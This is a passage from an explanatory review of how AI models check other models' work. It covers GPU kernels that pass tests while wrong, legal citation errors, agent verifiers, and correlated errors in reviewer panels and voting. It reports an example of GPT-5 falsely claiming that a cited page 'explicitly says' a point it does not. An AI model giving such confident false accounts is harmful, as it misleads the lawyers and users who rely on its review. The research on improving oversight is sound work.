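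The researchers therefore added hidden tests that tripled the inputs, shrank them to a hundredth or reversed their signs. The last of these catches the ReLU trick. But a kernel by Kimi K2.6 passed all of them and was still wrong. It was supposed to calculate the hinge loss, which measures how well predictions match targets of +1 or −1:

loss = average of max(0, 1 − prediction × target)

The predictions form a square table with 32,768 rows and columns, and the targets form a list of 32,768 entries. PyTorch, the software library behind the trusted program, matches such a list to the table's columns, so every prediction in column 5 should use the fifth target. The kernel instead used the fifth target for every prediction in row 5.

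The difference is obvious on a small table. Suppose the targets are +1 and −1, the first row of predictions is 0.9 and 0.1, and the second is 0.8 and 0.3. Matching targets to columns gives losses of 0.1, 1.1, 0.2 and 1.3, which average 0.675. Matching them to rows gives 0.1, 0.9, 1.8 and 1.3, which average 1.025.

The test misses the error on the large random table. Every row and every column averages close to 0.5, so both versions return about 1 − m/2, where m is the average target. They typically differ by around 0.00001, and the test allows a difference of 0.001. Tripling the numbers or reversing their signs doesn't expose the error either, because the numbers remain random. Real predictions are not random because they should match their targets, so the kernel could be badly wrong in actual use.

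Two general-purpose reviewers, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, caught the mistake by reading the kernel. Both explained that the kernel matched the targets to rows instead of columns. Being able to compare it with the trusted program gave them an important advantage, as a reference solution does for a reviewer of proofs.

Zhang and colleagues had the same two models review all 453 kernels that had passed every test and beaten PyTorch's speed:

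| Verdict | Kernels |
|---|---|
| Both reviewers flagged it | 6 |
| Only Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged it | 8 |
| Only GPT-5.5 flagged it | 34 |
| Neither flagged it | 405 |

The researchers examined the six kernels that both reviewers had flagged and judged four to be wrong. The other two had a fixed size written into the code, such as 64 channels, and would fail on larger inputs. GPU programmers normally do this because they know the size in advance and can use it to make the code faster. The false alarms resemble the one in Sun's study, where a reviewer did not apply a convention about Lie groups. But the prompt had told these reviewers to consider whether a kernel worked for inputs of any size, so they may have flagged the two kernels because of the instructions, not because they lacked the knowledge.

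Counting only the kernels that both reviewers flagged probably understates the number of errors. Zhang and colleagues describe the eight cases that only Claude flagged as incorrect algebra that happened to give nearly the right output, so these seem to be real mistakes. Most of the flags that only GPT-5.5 raised concerned unusual inputs and were debatable. The researchers do not report an expert check of the 405 kernels that neither model flagged, so the detection rate is unknown.

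### Better tests for specialized code

Some errors that look as if they need an expert reader become easy to find with better-chosen tests. Sarkar (2026), in *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, planted errors of a kind that language models are known to make. One is in softmax, an operation that turns a row of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1:

share of xᵢ = e^(xᵢ) / Σ e^(xⱼ)

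A kernel usually handles a fixed number of values at a time. If it handles four and the row has three, it has to fill the empty slot. The right choice is −∞, because e^(−∞) is 0 and adds nothing to the sum. The faulty kernel uses 0, which adds e⁰ = 1 to the sum. For a row of three zeros, each share should be 1/3, but the faulty kernel gives 1/4.

The error disappears when the row fills all the slots. The kernel never failed in ten tests with regular sizes, but it failed six of ten with awkward sizes. Sarkar's wider tests, which varied the size and the number format and used a stricter tolerance, caught all nine faulty kernels in the main experiment and passed all 15 correct ones. Sarkar chose both the errors and the tests, so we should not expect perfect results on errors that occur naturally.

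However, natural errors of this sort appear to be common. Shah and Shrestha (2026), in *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, rechecked 2,638 machine-written kernels that another system had accepted as correct. Their stricter checks rejected 1,487 kernels (56% of the collection) that the field's standard test accepts, and accepted only 14 that the standard test rejects.

An expert who knows about empty slots can write a test for them, and a reviewer without that knowledge can run it. This may be the most practical way to make up for what a reviewer doesn't know about specialized code, as long as someone foresees the error.

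### What a reviewer gains by opening the files

Other kinds of work resemble code in this respect. A reviewer can recalculate the formulas in a financial spreadsheet, or check the mail system for an email that an agent claims to have sent. In *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments*, Dücker, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested how much access to such evidence helps reviewers. Their experiment nearly isolates the third gap between generator and reviewer, the difference in access to tools and information.

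The first set of requirements came from 24 investment-banking tasks that AI agents had attempted, such as building a model of a merger. Two bankers judged whether the agents had met each of the 2,464 requirements, and a senior reviewer settled disagreements. The second set had 396 requirements from 24 personal-productivity tasks, such as managing a schedule.

Four review systems then judged the same work. One of them, the researchers' own Gandalf, works inside the agent's computing environment, where it can open the original files, run code and decide what to check next, but cannot alter the agent's work.

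| System | What it examines | Wrong verdicts, banking | Wrong verdicts, productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gandalf | Original files and tools, in any order | 9.2% | 5.3% |
| AutoRubric | A log of the agent's actions | 11.1% | 7.6% |
| Archipelago | Text extracted from changed files | 10.3% | 21.8% |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | Files, through a fixed series of steps | 18.5% | 19.8% |

On the banking tasks, opening the files was only slightly better than reading extracted text. It helped with recalculating figures, where Gandalf was wrong 7.0% of the time and Archipelago 9.0%, but not with tracing a number from one sheet or file to another. Gandalf was wrong on 15.4% of the tracing checks, slightly more than the two systems that never opened the files.

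The productivity tasks often depended on what had happened outside the documents, such as whether the agent had sent a message. Extracted text was poor evidence of this, and Archipelago's error rate doubled. The action log was much more useful because it recorded sent messages. So a reviewer needs access to evidence of whether the requirement was met, which is not always in a file. Access alone is not enough, since Agent-as-a-Judge could open files and still did badly. The four systems differ in many ways, so we cannot attribute all of Gandalf's lead to access.

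With some models, a system's access mattered more than the strength of its model. The researchers scored the systems by F1, with unmet requirements as the positive class. Gandalf scored 0.847 with GPT-5.4 Nano, the smallest model in its family, while Archipelago scored 0.765 with the full GPT-5.4. But with Gemini 3 Flash, Gandalf and Archipelago were almost equal, at 0.864 and 0.852.

Dücker and colleagues also gave Gandalf written guidance on the field's conventions, such as when accountants show a number as negative. The guidance made Gandalf stricter, so it caught more unmet requirements but also raised more false alarms, with no measurable effect on F1. One likely reason F1 didn't change is that many requirements already stated the expected answer, such as a value within 5% of $102.1 billion. Guidance might help more where the reviewer can't judge the work without knowing the convention.

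### What running code cannot show

A test can reveal only the failures its author thought to look for, and software projects rely on their maintainers to notice the rest. In *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the evaluation organization METR compared maintainers' judgments with test results on SWE-bench Verified. In this benchmark, AI agents try to fix real problems in open-source projects and succeed if their fixes pass the projects' own tests.

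Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 of the agents' pull requests without knowing who had written them. They would have rejected about half of those that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for the fact that they accepted only 68% of the human solutions their projects had once merged. Some of the rejected changes were badly written or ignored the project's standards. Others broke unrelated code or did not solve the original problem. The agents used models from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better, but the tests would still not measure how readable the code is.

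Some errors do not affect the output. A data race occurs when two parts of a program use the same memory at the same time and at least one of them changes it, so the result depends on which acts first. *LARK* (2026) reports one in a softmax kernel from llm.c, a project for training language models. The kernel discards the affected value, so its output is correct on every run. The race still breaks a basic rule of parallel programming, and a later edit that used the value could turn it into a visible bug. LARK found the race by having AI agents write a formal proof that the kernel was correct, which the proof checker Lean rejected.

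Reading code can find errors that tests don't cover, but a typical mistake is to assume that a function does what the reader expects instead of following it step by step. Models sometimes did this in *Agentic Code Reasoning* (2026) when they judged patches (small code changes) without running them.

Another option is to generate new tests automatically. A differential test runs a patch and a trusted solution on the same inputs and compares their outputs, so nobody has to specify the correct output in advance. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) discusses an audit that tried this on 877 patches that had passed SWE-bench's usual tests. Running all the developers' available tests showed that 68 of the patches were wrong. Differential tests flagged 260, including 215 that the developers' tests had missed.

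People then examined 77 of the flagged patches. They judged 22 to be wrong and 4 to be correct, but could not decide about the other 51. A differential test can turn up an input whose correct output is unclear, or a quirk that the trusted solution introduced by accident. In such cases, running the code shows what each version does, but a reviewer still has to find out what the program was supposed to do.

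## Checking legal answers, contracts and citations

To check a legal argument, a reviewer usually has to find the sources the argument cites, read them and know which are still good law, because it cannot run the argument as it would a program.

Most subtle legal errors involve real sources. An answer may cite a real case for something the court never held, or attribute one party's argument to the court. It may apply a rule from the wrong state or rely on a decision that a later court overruled. In a contract, the error may be a conflict between two clauses. One might give a customer 60 days to pay, while another, ten pages later, lets the supplier cancel if an invoice is still unpaid after 30. Each clause looks normal, so a reviewer has to read them together to find the conflict.

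### A case cited for a rule it overturned

Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, give an example from Lexis+ AI, a research tool that LexisNexis sells to lawyers. The tool stated that when a driver cannot produce identification, it is reasonable to make a limited search of places in the car where the driver may have hidden a wallet. It said the court had upheld such a search in *Arturo D.*, and it cited a later case, *People v. Lopez*.

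Both cases are real, but *Lopez* discusses *Arturo D.* only to overturn it. The tool therefore presented a rule as current law and cited the case that had ended it. A reviewer that only checked that *Lopez* exists would accept the answer, and one that searched *Lopez* for "Arturo D." might take the mention as support. To catch the error, the reviewer has to read what the court decided about *Arturo D.* or look that case up in a citator, a database that records how later courts have treated each decision.

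### How often specialist legal tools were wrong

Magesh and colleagues put 202 legal questions to Lexis+ AI and two Thomson Reuters tools, Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. All three search legal documents before they answer, so their advantage over a general-purpose model is mainly access to information. GPT-4 answered the same questions without a database for comparison. The researchers registered the questions in advance, so they could not pick only questions the tools got wrong.

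The researchers graded every answer for correctness by hand. If an answer was correct, they checked whether its citations supported it. An answer counted as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support the claim. It counted as incomplete if the tool refused to answer or gave no source for a key claim. Another grader independently marked 48 of the answers and agreed with the original grade on 85% of them.

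| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% |

All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4. Ask Practical Law AI's rate was low mostly because it gave incomplete answers, and nearly half of its complete answers contained hallucinations. Westlaw's answers were the longest, averaging 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, so they had more chances to include an error.

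These rates do not measure how often a real source failed to support a claim. The researchers checked citations only in correct answers, so an answer that misreported a real case, as in the *Lopez* example, was counted as incorrect. Their examples suggest misreporting was common. In several, Westlaw's tool stated the opposite of what a court had held, and in one it claimed that the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed the US Supreme Court on a question of federal law, which is impossible.

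The rates apply to the versions the researchers tested between March and May 2024. LexisNexis released a new version soon afterward, and the tools have had more than two years to change.

More recently, in *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) had eight generations of general-purpose ChatGPT models draft legal documents and checked more than 8,000 of their citations. About 25% of the citations from early GPT-3.5 models named a case that did not exist or did not match the reference. The rate fell to 1.2% for GPT-4o in mid-2024 but rose to 6.6% for GPT-5.1. Newer models also cited less famous cases, which are harder to verify. The true share of bad citations must be higher, because the researchers did not check whether the real cases supported the claims.

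### Checking that a source exists

Checking that a cited source is real (an existence check) is much easier than checking that it backs up the claim (a support check). The citation "*Aves v. Shah*, 997 F.2d 762, 767" refers to a case that begins on page 762 of volume 997 in a series of published court decisions, with the relevant passage on page 767. Software with no knowledge of law can look up the volume and first page and check that the case name matches. This would have caught the cases that ChatGPT made up in *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 lawsuit in which a New York judge sanctioned two attorneys for filing a brief that cited them.

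Liu and colleagues tested models on both kinds of check. They took 1,000 excerpts from federal appeal briefs filed before 2022 and planted errors in half of them. They added 300 descriptions of court decisions written by language models, 258 of which were wrong. The reviewers could search the web and CourtListener, a free database of court opinions. The test therefore measures access to information as well as ability, because a reviewer has to find the evidence before judging it.

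Without these tools, GPT-5 caught 58% of the errors. With the tools and a running record of what it had already verified, it caught 84%, but only 41% of its flags were real errors. Claude Opus 4.8, running in Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, caught fewer errors (63%), but 76% of its flags were real.

| Type of error | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Case does not exist | 100% | 94% |
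| Case name does not match the reference | 100% | 84% |
| One or two words changed in a quotation | 95% | 72% |
| Source does not support the claim | 83% | 66% |
| Wrong page | 53% | 4% |

The 83% for unsupported claims may overstate the reviewer's ability. Many of these errors came from the model-written descriptions, and 86% of those descriptions were wrong, so a reviewer could have scored well by flagging all of them.

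Wrong page numbers were hard to catch partly because many cases have page numbers only in the commercial databases Westlaw and LexisNexis. About a fifth of the opinions the reviewers retrieved had no page numbers or no usable text.

Gaps in the free database also caused false alarms. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66% of the 132 correct citations that CourtListener could not find, apparently treating a failed search as proof that the case was invented. GPT-5 flagged 25% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 11%. When GPT-5 could not find the 2006 case *Walters v. Benedict College*, it searched the web, found a federal court document that cited the case, and accepted the citation. This kind of check is reasonable for older cases, but it will become less reliable as invented citations spread. Liu and colleagues know of more than 1,000 court filings that contain them.

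### What database lookups add

*HALLMARK* is the closest controlled evidence on how much lookups help, though it covers academic references instead of legal ones. It tests only whether details such as the title and authors are right, not whether the cited paper supports the claim.

One part of *HALLMARK* uses natural errors, drawn from 341 references that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote for short literature reviews. Two researchers had checked these references by hand. Claude Sonnet 4.6, working from memory, caught 94% of GPT-3.5's bad references but only 58% of GPT-4's.

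This seems to match Zhou and colleagues' finding that stronger generators make errors that are harder to detect, although an ability gap cannot be the cause here because Claude Sonnet 4.6 is far more capable than either generator. GPT-4 invented fewer papers than GPT-3.5 did, and more of its errors were wrong details, usually the authors, in references to real papers. Detecting these errors requires knowing exact facts.

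Almost every reviewer working alone missed most of the references with swapped authors. GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each caught at most a quarter of them. So did bibtex-updater, a program by the benchmark's researchers that looks references up in databases. It found the real paper by its title and then accepted the reference without checking the authors again. Qwen3-235B caught 92%, but it also flagged 86% of the correct references. Only 12 references had swapped authors, so the catch rates are rough.

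Combining a model with the program worked better. Given the option to use bibtex-updater, GPT-5.1 raised its detection rate on the 341 references from 85% to 98% and cut its false alarm rate from 29% to 5%. But it left 22 references undecided and caught only 4 of the 12 with swapped authors.

On the benchmark's main set, mostly machine learning papers, the same combination again detected 98% of bad references but flagged 47% of correct ones. Lookups also raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's false alarm rate from about 13% to 43%. The models tended to flag a reference as soon as one database had no record of it, even though every database lacks some real papers.

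The researchers tested this explanation with simple rules and no model at all. They searched for each title in three databases:

| Rule | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Flag if any database lacks the title | 84% | 73% |
| Flag if most databases lack the title | 42% | 20% |
| Flag only if all three lack the title | 25% | 5% |

The strictest rule avoids most false alarms but misses references that give wrong details for real papers, because the titles are in the databases. A good checker therefore has to compare the details too. The most accurate system ran bibtex-updater first and used a model only for the one-fifth of references the program could not settle. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the model, it caught 99% of bad references with 4% false alarms. The researchers regard this result as an upper bound because they developed the program alongside the benchmark.

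### Checking that a source supports the claim

A reviewer may have the right source and still misread it. Verma (2026) tested this in *Is this Citation on Point?* by giving reviewers the text of the cited page and the paragraph that cited it. The reviewers did not have to find anything or remember the case, so the experiment mainly tested how carefully they read.

Verma took about 2,000 citations from US court opinions and several hundred from legal briefs, and altered them in three ways. The easiest errors to catch were citations to an unrelated case, and models found 93% to 100% of them. For opinions, Verma also swapped in another case cited in the same document, and models caught 74% to 93% of these errors. The hardest errors to catch were citations to the right case with the wrong page number. Models caught 37% to 61% of these in opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs.

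In one example, a court opinion quotes a 1993 case about the Trump casinos for the principle that "statements must be analyzed in context." Verma changed the cited page from 364, where the quotation appears, to 371, which describes competition among casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation and wrongly claimed that the page "explicitly says" something similar.

GPT-5 made claims like this for about two thirds of the page errors it missed. A lawyer who trusted the explanation would have no reason to open the page. The model may have drawn on the citing paragraph or on its memory of a well-known case. If memory is the cause, familiarity with a field could sometimes make a reviewer worse at checking what a source contains.

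An ordinary text search could have flagged many of these errors for a closer look. When GPT-5 missed a wrong page and the paragraph contained a direct quotation, the quoted words were absent from that page 92% of the time.

Verma also tried a stricter prompt that told the reviewer to look for any quoted words and not to accept a page just because it was on the right topic. The table shows results for court opinions.

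| Reviewer | Wrong pages caught | False alarms | Wrong pages caught, stricter prompt | False alarms, stricter prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37% | 4% | 52% | 5% |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 49% | 16% | 66% | 23% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 60% | 13% | 73% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56% | 11% | 68% | 14% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59% | 12% | 78% | 36% |

Verma concludes that the prompt made models more suspicious without making them more selective. That is true of Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose d′ (the measure of discrimination used earlier) fell from about 1.4 to 1.1. But Claude Opus 4.6 caught many more wrong pages with hardly any extra false alarms, and its d′ rose from about 1.4 to 1.7. Extra reasoning also helped GPT-5.4 on both measures.

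Some of the altered citations may still have been acceptable, because a neighboring page can support the same point. Three legal analysts checked a small sample, and their judgments matched the intended labels an average of 88% of the time for opinions and 84% for briefs.

There is almost no evidence on whether reviewers notice that a later court has overruled a case. Verma did not test this, and CourtListener does not record which cases are still good law. The closest evidence is a side test in which Verma replaced a correct citation with a case that the cited opinion had criticized or declined to follow. GPT-5 caught 73% of the substitutions that used a criticized case and 91% of those that used a case the opinion had declined to follow, but each set had fewer than 40 examples.

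Reliance on an overruled case may be especially hard to catch when the answer doesn't cite the case. Magesh and colleagues found that Westlaw's tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing it, possibly because the software removes citations to cases that its citator has marked as overruled. A reviewer then has no citation to check and must already know the relevant law or find it independently.

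### Contracts with planted flaws

*Better Call CLAUSE* (Roy Choudhury, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest test on contracts, CLAUSE, which contains more than 7,500 altered contracts. The alterations introduce five kinds of flaw: ambiguous wording, missing terms, inconsistent terminology, broken structure and direct contradictions. Each kind comes in two versions. One conflicts with another part of the contract, so a reviewer can find it by careful reading alone. The other conflicts with outside law, so finding it also takes legal knowledge.

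Four general-purpose models judged whether contracts contained a flaw. The share of unaltered contracts each model flagged can be calculated from its published accuracy, precision and recall. The table gives approximate results for commercial contracts in which ambiguous wording conflicted with another part of the document.

| Reviewer | Altered contracts flagged | Unaltered contracts flagged |
|---|---|---|
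| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 80% | 74% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 72% | 88% |
| GPT-4o mini | 51% | 82% |

Roy Choudhury and colleagues rank Gemini 2.5 Flash first because it has the highest F1, but it flagged nearly every contract and could not tell the two groups apart.

Two of the other models flagged unaltered contracts much more often than altered ones, which is worse than guessing. Real flaws in the original contracts cannot explain this, because the altered copies would share most of them. Something else about the documents or how the models received them probably influenced the verdicts, so these results are weak evidence about the models' legal skill.

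The models also had to explain the flaws and name the law a clause violated. Their explanations were clear but incomplete, and even the best model named the right law less than 14% of the time. Other models graded these answers.

The benchmark has further weaknesses. Gemini 2.0 Flash planted the flaws, and three language-technology researchers, not lawyers, checked a quarter of them. One legal expert confirmed that the categories of flaw were realistic. All four reviewer models are small or old by current standards. The contract and evidence law questions in FindTheFlaws have better expert labels but include only 40 solutions.

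### Model judges compared with lawyers

Several studies measure how closely models agree with legal experts when both grade the same work:

- *PRBench* (2025) had models and experts check answers to 101 professional tasks against lists of criteria. GPT-4.1 and o4-mini agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other, with a kappa of about 0.60 in each case. Claude Haiku 4.5 was slightly worse, at 0.54.
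- *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (2025) compared ten models with two groups of Korean lawyers on 44 problems. The graders checked whether an answer raised each legal issue and reached the right conclusion on it. Strong models agreed well with the lawyers, but weaker open models did not.
- *AppellateGen* (2026) compared a model judge with four legal experts on 50 appeal cases. Kappa was 0.45 for the predicted outcome. The correlation between their scores was 0.77 for consistency of the verdict but only 0.45 for consistency with the facts.

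In the first two studies, the graders had a detailed list of what to look for, much like the marking schemes for olympiad proofs. A reviewer of new legal work rarely has such a list. Agreement on grades also doesn't show how often a model misses specific errors that a lawyer would catch.

No one appears to have published a test of a general-purpose model reviewing a specialist legal tool's answers. The answers that Magesh and colleagues collected would suit such a test, because people with legal expertise have already graded all of them. Researchers could give these answers to reviewer models, with and without access to a citator, and count how many hallucinations each model rejects.

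## Using several reviewers and calling in a stronger one

Even the best reviewers in these cases missed some errors, so a developer may want to add more reviewers or pass doubtful answers to a stronger one. How much this helps depends on whether the extra reviewers catch errors that the first ones miss.

Suppose that each of three reviewers detects 40% of errors and wrongly rejects 10% of correct answers, and that their mistakes are independent. If each reviewer rejects an answer with probability p, the chance that at least two reject it is 3p² − 2p³, the majority formula used earlier for three clinicians. The chance that at least one rejects it is 1 − (1 − p)³. The table applies these formulas to 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong.

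| Rule | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Errors caught | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer working alone | 40% | 10% | 40 | 90 |
| Reject if at least two of three object | 35% | 3% | 35 | 25 |
| Reject if any of three objects | 78% | 27% | 78 | 244 |

A majority vote catches fewer errors than one reviewer. According to the Condorcet jury theorem, voting makes a group more reliable than its members if each member is right more than half the time. These reviewers accept about 90% of correct answers but catch only 40% of wrong ones, so voting removes most of the false alarms but also some of the detections. Rejecting an answer whenever any reviewer objects nearly doubles the detection rate, but then only about one in four rejected answers is actually wrong.

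If the three reviewers always gave the same verdict, all three rules would perform like a single reviewer. Real panels fall between full agreement and full independence.

### Nine reviewers worth about two

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested a panel of nine models from seven families. Each model decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The test had 1,000 sentence pairs, each labeled by 100 people, and the most common label counted as correct.

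The size of a panel of independent reviewers that would give equally precise results is

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Here, k is the number of reviewers and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine reviewers and a correlation of 0.39, n_eff is about 2.2. Adding more reviewers with the same correlation could never raise n_eff above 1/0.39, or about 2.6.

All nine models on the panel were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs, which would almost never happen if their errors were independent. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. Their majority vote was right on 72.0% of the pairs, almost the same as the best single model (71.8%). Independent models with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. On a similar set of sentences, the panel scored 77.7% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone scored 84.2%.

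Kohli deliberately included many pairs that people disagree about, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings that differ from the majority's. But the panel also had an n_eff of about 2 on a different task, choosing the better of two responses.

### Do better models make more similar mistakes?

Two studies suggest that more capable models tend to make the same mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models gave more similar answers, even after accounting for the agreement expected from their higher accuracy. Question difficulty explained little of the trend. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. More accurate models did so more often, as did models from the same developer.

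Newer models show the same tendency. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 chose the better of two responses in 400 pairs. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and two of them were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be. By the formula above, the three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges.

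Wrong labels could explain part of this. Suppose 3% of the labels are wrong and all three judges answer those pairs correctly, while making independent mistakes on 5% of the other pairs. Their apparent errors would then have a correlation of about 0.36, even though their real mistakes were unrelated. Hossain and colleagues found that flipping up to 10% of the labels barely changed the correlation among ten smaller judges, but those judges made so many mistakes that wrong labels mattered less.

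*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* found that three leading models' errors overlapped by only 16% to 21%. That seems low next to the 0.56, but reviewers with low error rates would overlap even less if their errors were independent. Suppose overlap means the items both models misjudged, as a share of those at least one misjudged. Two independent reviewers that each misjudge 8% of items would both misjudge 0.64% of them, and at least one would misjudge 15.4%, an overlap of about 4%. The three models had error rates of roughly 5% to 9% on the research tasks, so their 16% overlap there is about four times what independence would produce.

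On the same measure, the judges in Hossain and colleagues' experiment overlapped by a little over 40%, so a real difference remains between the two studies. The tasks may explain it. Models checking explicit requirements differed in how strictly they read them, so each made its own kind of mistake. Choosing the better response depends more on general ideas of quality, which models may have picked up from similar training. The two studies also used different models, so we cannot be sure that the tasks explain the difference.

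Leading models' errors are also correlated in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 among the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. These figures do not translate directly to reviewing, because an unexpected event makes every forecaster look wrong in the same direction.

### Choosing reviewers that err differently

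Models from different companies may still make similar errors. Hossain and colleagues found that leading models from different companies had about the same error correlation (0.42) as three Gemini models (0.40). *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) compared fact-checking models from the Qwen and Gemma families. The Gemma judge's errors were more similar to the larger Qwen judge's than the two Qwen judges' errors were to each other. The gain from replacing a judge's verdicts with those of a multi-step system ranged from 3 points when their errors were most similar to 10 points when they were least similar. The study tried only six combinations, but its results suggest choosing reviewers by comparing their errors on labeled examples rather than by company.

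Weaker models can add variety to a panel, but their different opinions help less when they are usually wrong. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, the errors of leading models and small open ones had an average correlation of only 0.07, and adding five small models to six leading ones raised n_eff from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. The mixed panel did better on a set of safety comparisons, at 71.3% against 68.0%, where the leading models were much less accurate.

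Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, examined whether a second model needs to be stronger or just different. They did not ask it for a verdict. They had it read a question and another model's answer, and calculated how unlikely it found each token:

surprise = exp(−(1/T) Σ log p_t)

T is the number of tokens in the answer, and p_t is the probability the second model gave to token t, given everything before it. The surprise is 2 if the model gives every token a probability of 1/2, and 100 if it gives every token a probability of 1/100. High surprise suggests the answer is wrong.

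On the multiple-choice test MMLU, the second model was not more useful when its lead in accuracy was larger. Pairs of models 6 points apart did about as well as pairs 47 points apart. One of the best results came from two models of the same size, with Qwen-7B reading OLMo-7B's answers, though Qwen was about 15 points more accurate on the test. The AUROC, or the chance that Qwen gave a randomly chosen wrong answer a lower probability than a randomly chosen correct one, was 0.90.

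On TriviaQA, where models have to produce the answers to trivia questions themselves, a stronger second model did help. The average AUROC was 0.78 when the second model was much more accurate than the first and 0.59 when the two were similarly accurate. For one pair whose accuracy differed by only a point, it was 0.42, which is worse than guessing.

This suggests that a peer can fill a model's knowledge gap only if the peer has different gaps. On a multiple-choice test, the peer only has to recognize the right option, and models with different training have often learned different facts. Open trivia questions may depend on facts that both models lack, in which case a wrong answer does not look unlikely to the second model. By the same logic, a panel of general-purpose reviewers could catch a specialist's error if at least one of them had learned the relevant fact, but adding reviewers would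 not help with facts found only in the specialist's own sources.

This is an inference from small models, none with more than 8 billion parameters. The second model was always at least as accurate as the first, so the study did not test a weaker reviewer. The TriviaQA trend also appears to come from a version of the test that supplied a passage to read, so it may partly reflect reading skill. Having the second model answer the question itself and comparing the two answers was simpler and worked better than measuring surprise, at least when the second model was clearly more accurate. It gave a higher AUROC on every test, including 0.90 on school arithmetic, compared with 0.62 for surprise.

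### When more votes let more errors through

Adding votes can even make a panel accept more wrong answers. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) showed this using existing verdicts from eight model judges. It compared the verdict of one randomly chosen judge with the majority of nine verdicts chosen the same way, where the same judge could vote more than once.

Nine votes raised the share of wrong answers accepted from 50.7% to 53.4% on competition mathematics problems, but cut it by a quarter on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

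The difference comes from how many judges accept each wrong answer. A majority of nine accepts a wrong answer only about 10% of the time if 30% of judges would accept it, but about 90% of the time if 70% would. Voting amplifies the more common verdict. At least six of the eight judges accepted a third of the wrong mathematics answers, so for many of these errors, extra votes only added support for the wrong answer.

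Accepting more wrong answers does not by itself make the accepted answers less reliable, because voting also changes how many correct answers get through. Iyengar proves that, given enough candidate answers to choose from, voting makes the accepted answers less reliable exactly when

F_k / F_1 > T_k / T_1

F is the share of wrong answers accepted, and T is the share of correct answers accepted, with either k votes or one. Across all the mathematics answers, F rose by 5.2% and T by 2.6%, so the condition held, but the effect was tiny. When the study compared the results for each problem and then averaged them, reliability barely changed. For the science questions, nine votes raised the chance of selecting a correct answer from 64 candidates by 4.8 percentage points.

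Repeated votes from one model have the same weakness, because voting doesn't correct an error the model makes most of the time. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, the open model GPT-OSS-120B checked coding requirements, and on a fifth of them its single verdicts were right only 10.5% of the time. Using nine votes instead of one lowered its overall score by 3.6 points. The other five models gained between 0.6 and 4 points, mostly from the first three to five votes. Voting on whole proofs had the same problem, so checking each proposed error separately worked better.

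These results are compatible with the low overlap in mistakes among the three leading models. The overlap figure covers every kind of mistake, including needless strictness, which a vote can correct if the other two models are more lenient. It does not show how many wrong answers all three would accept. To choose a voting rule, a developer needs to know how many reviewers accept each wrong answer, since two panels with the same average accuracy can behave very differently.

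### Stronger generators and fixed standards

Iyengar also compared faulty programs from models of different strengths. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, 1.5% of the faulty programs from the weak model Vicuna-7B passed the basic tests, compared with 31% of those from GPT-4o. Ranking 17 models by skill gave almost exactly the same order as ranking them by how often their faulty programs passed.

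The study then looked at 19 reward models, which give an answer a score instead of a verdict. When the same passing score was used for both generators, 16 of the 19 passed wrong mathematics answers from the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 more often than those from the 8-billion-parameter version. The researcher then set a separate passing score for each generator, so that 90% of its correct answers passed. With these scores, 9 of the 19 passed the larger model's wrong answers more often, which is about the number expected by chance.

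So these reward models scored all the larger model's answers higher without becoming worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, and a stricter passing score corrected for the higher scores. Some of the leniency that Zhou and colleagues found toward strong generators might have the same cause, since their reviewers also accepted more of the strong models' correct answers. A developer could test this by collecting labeled answers from each new generator and adjusting the passing score. A fixed set of software tests has no passing score to adjust, so the developer would have to add new tests.

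### Telling the reviewer to verify

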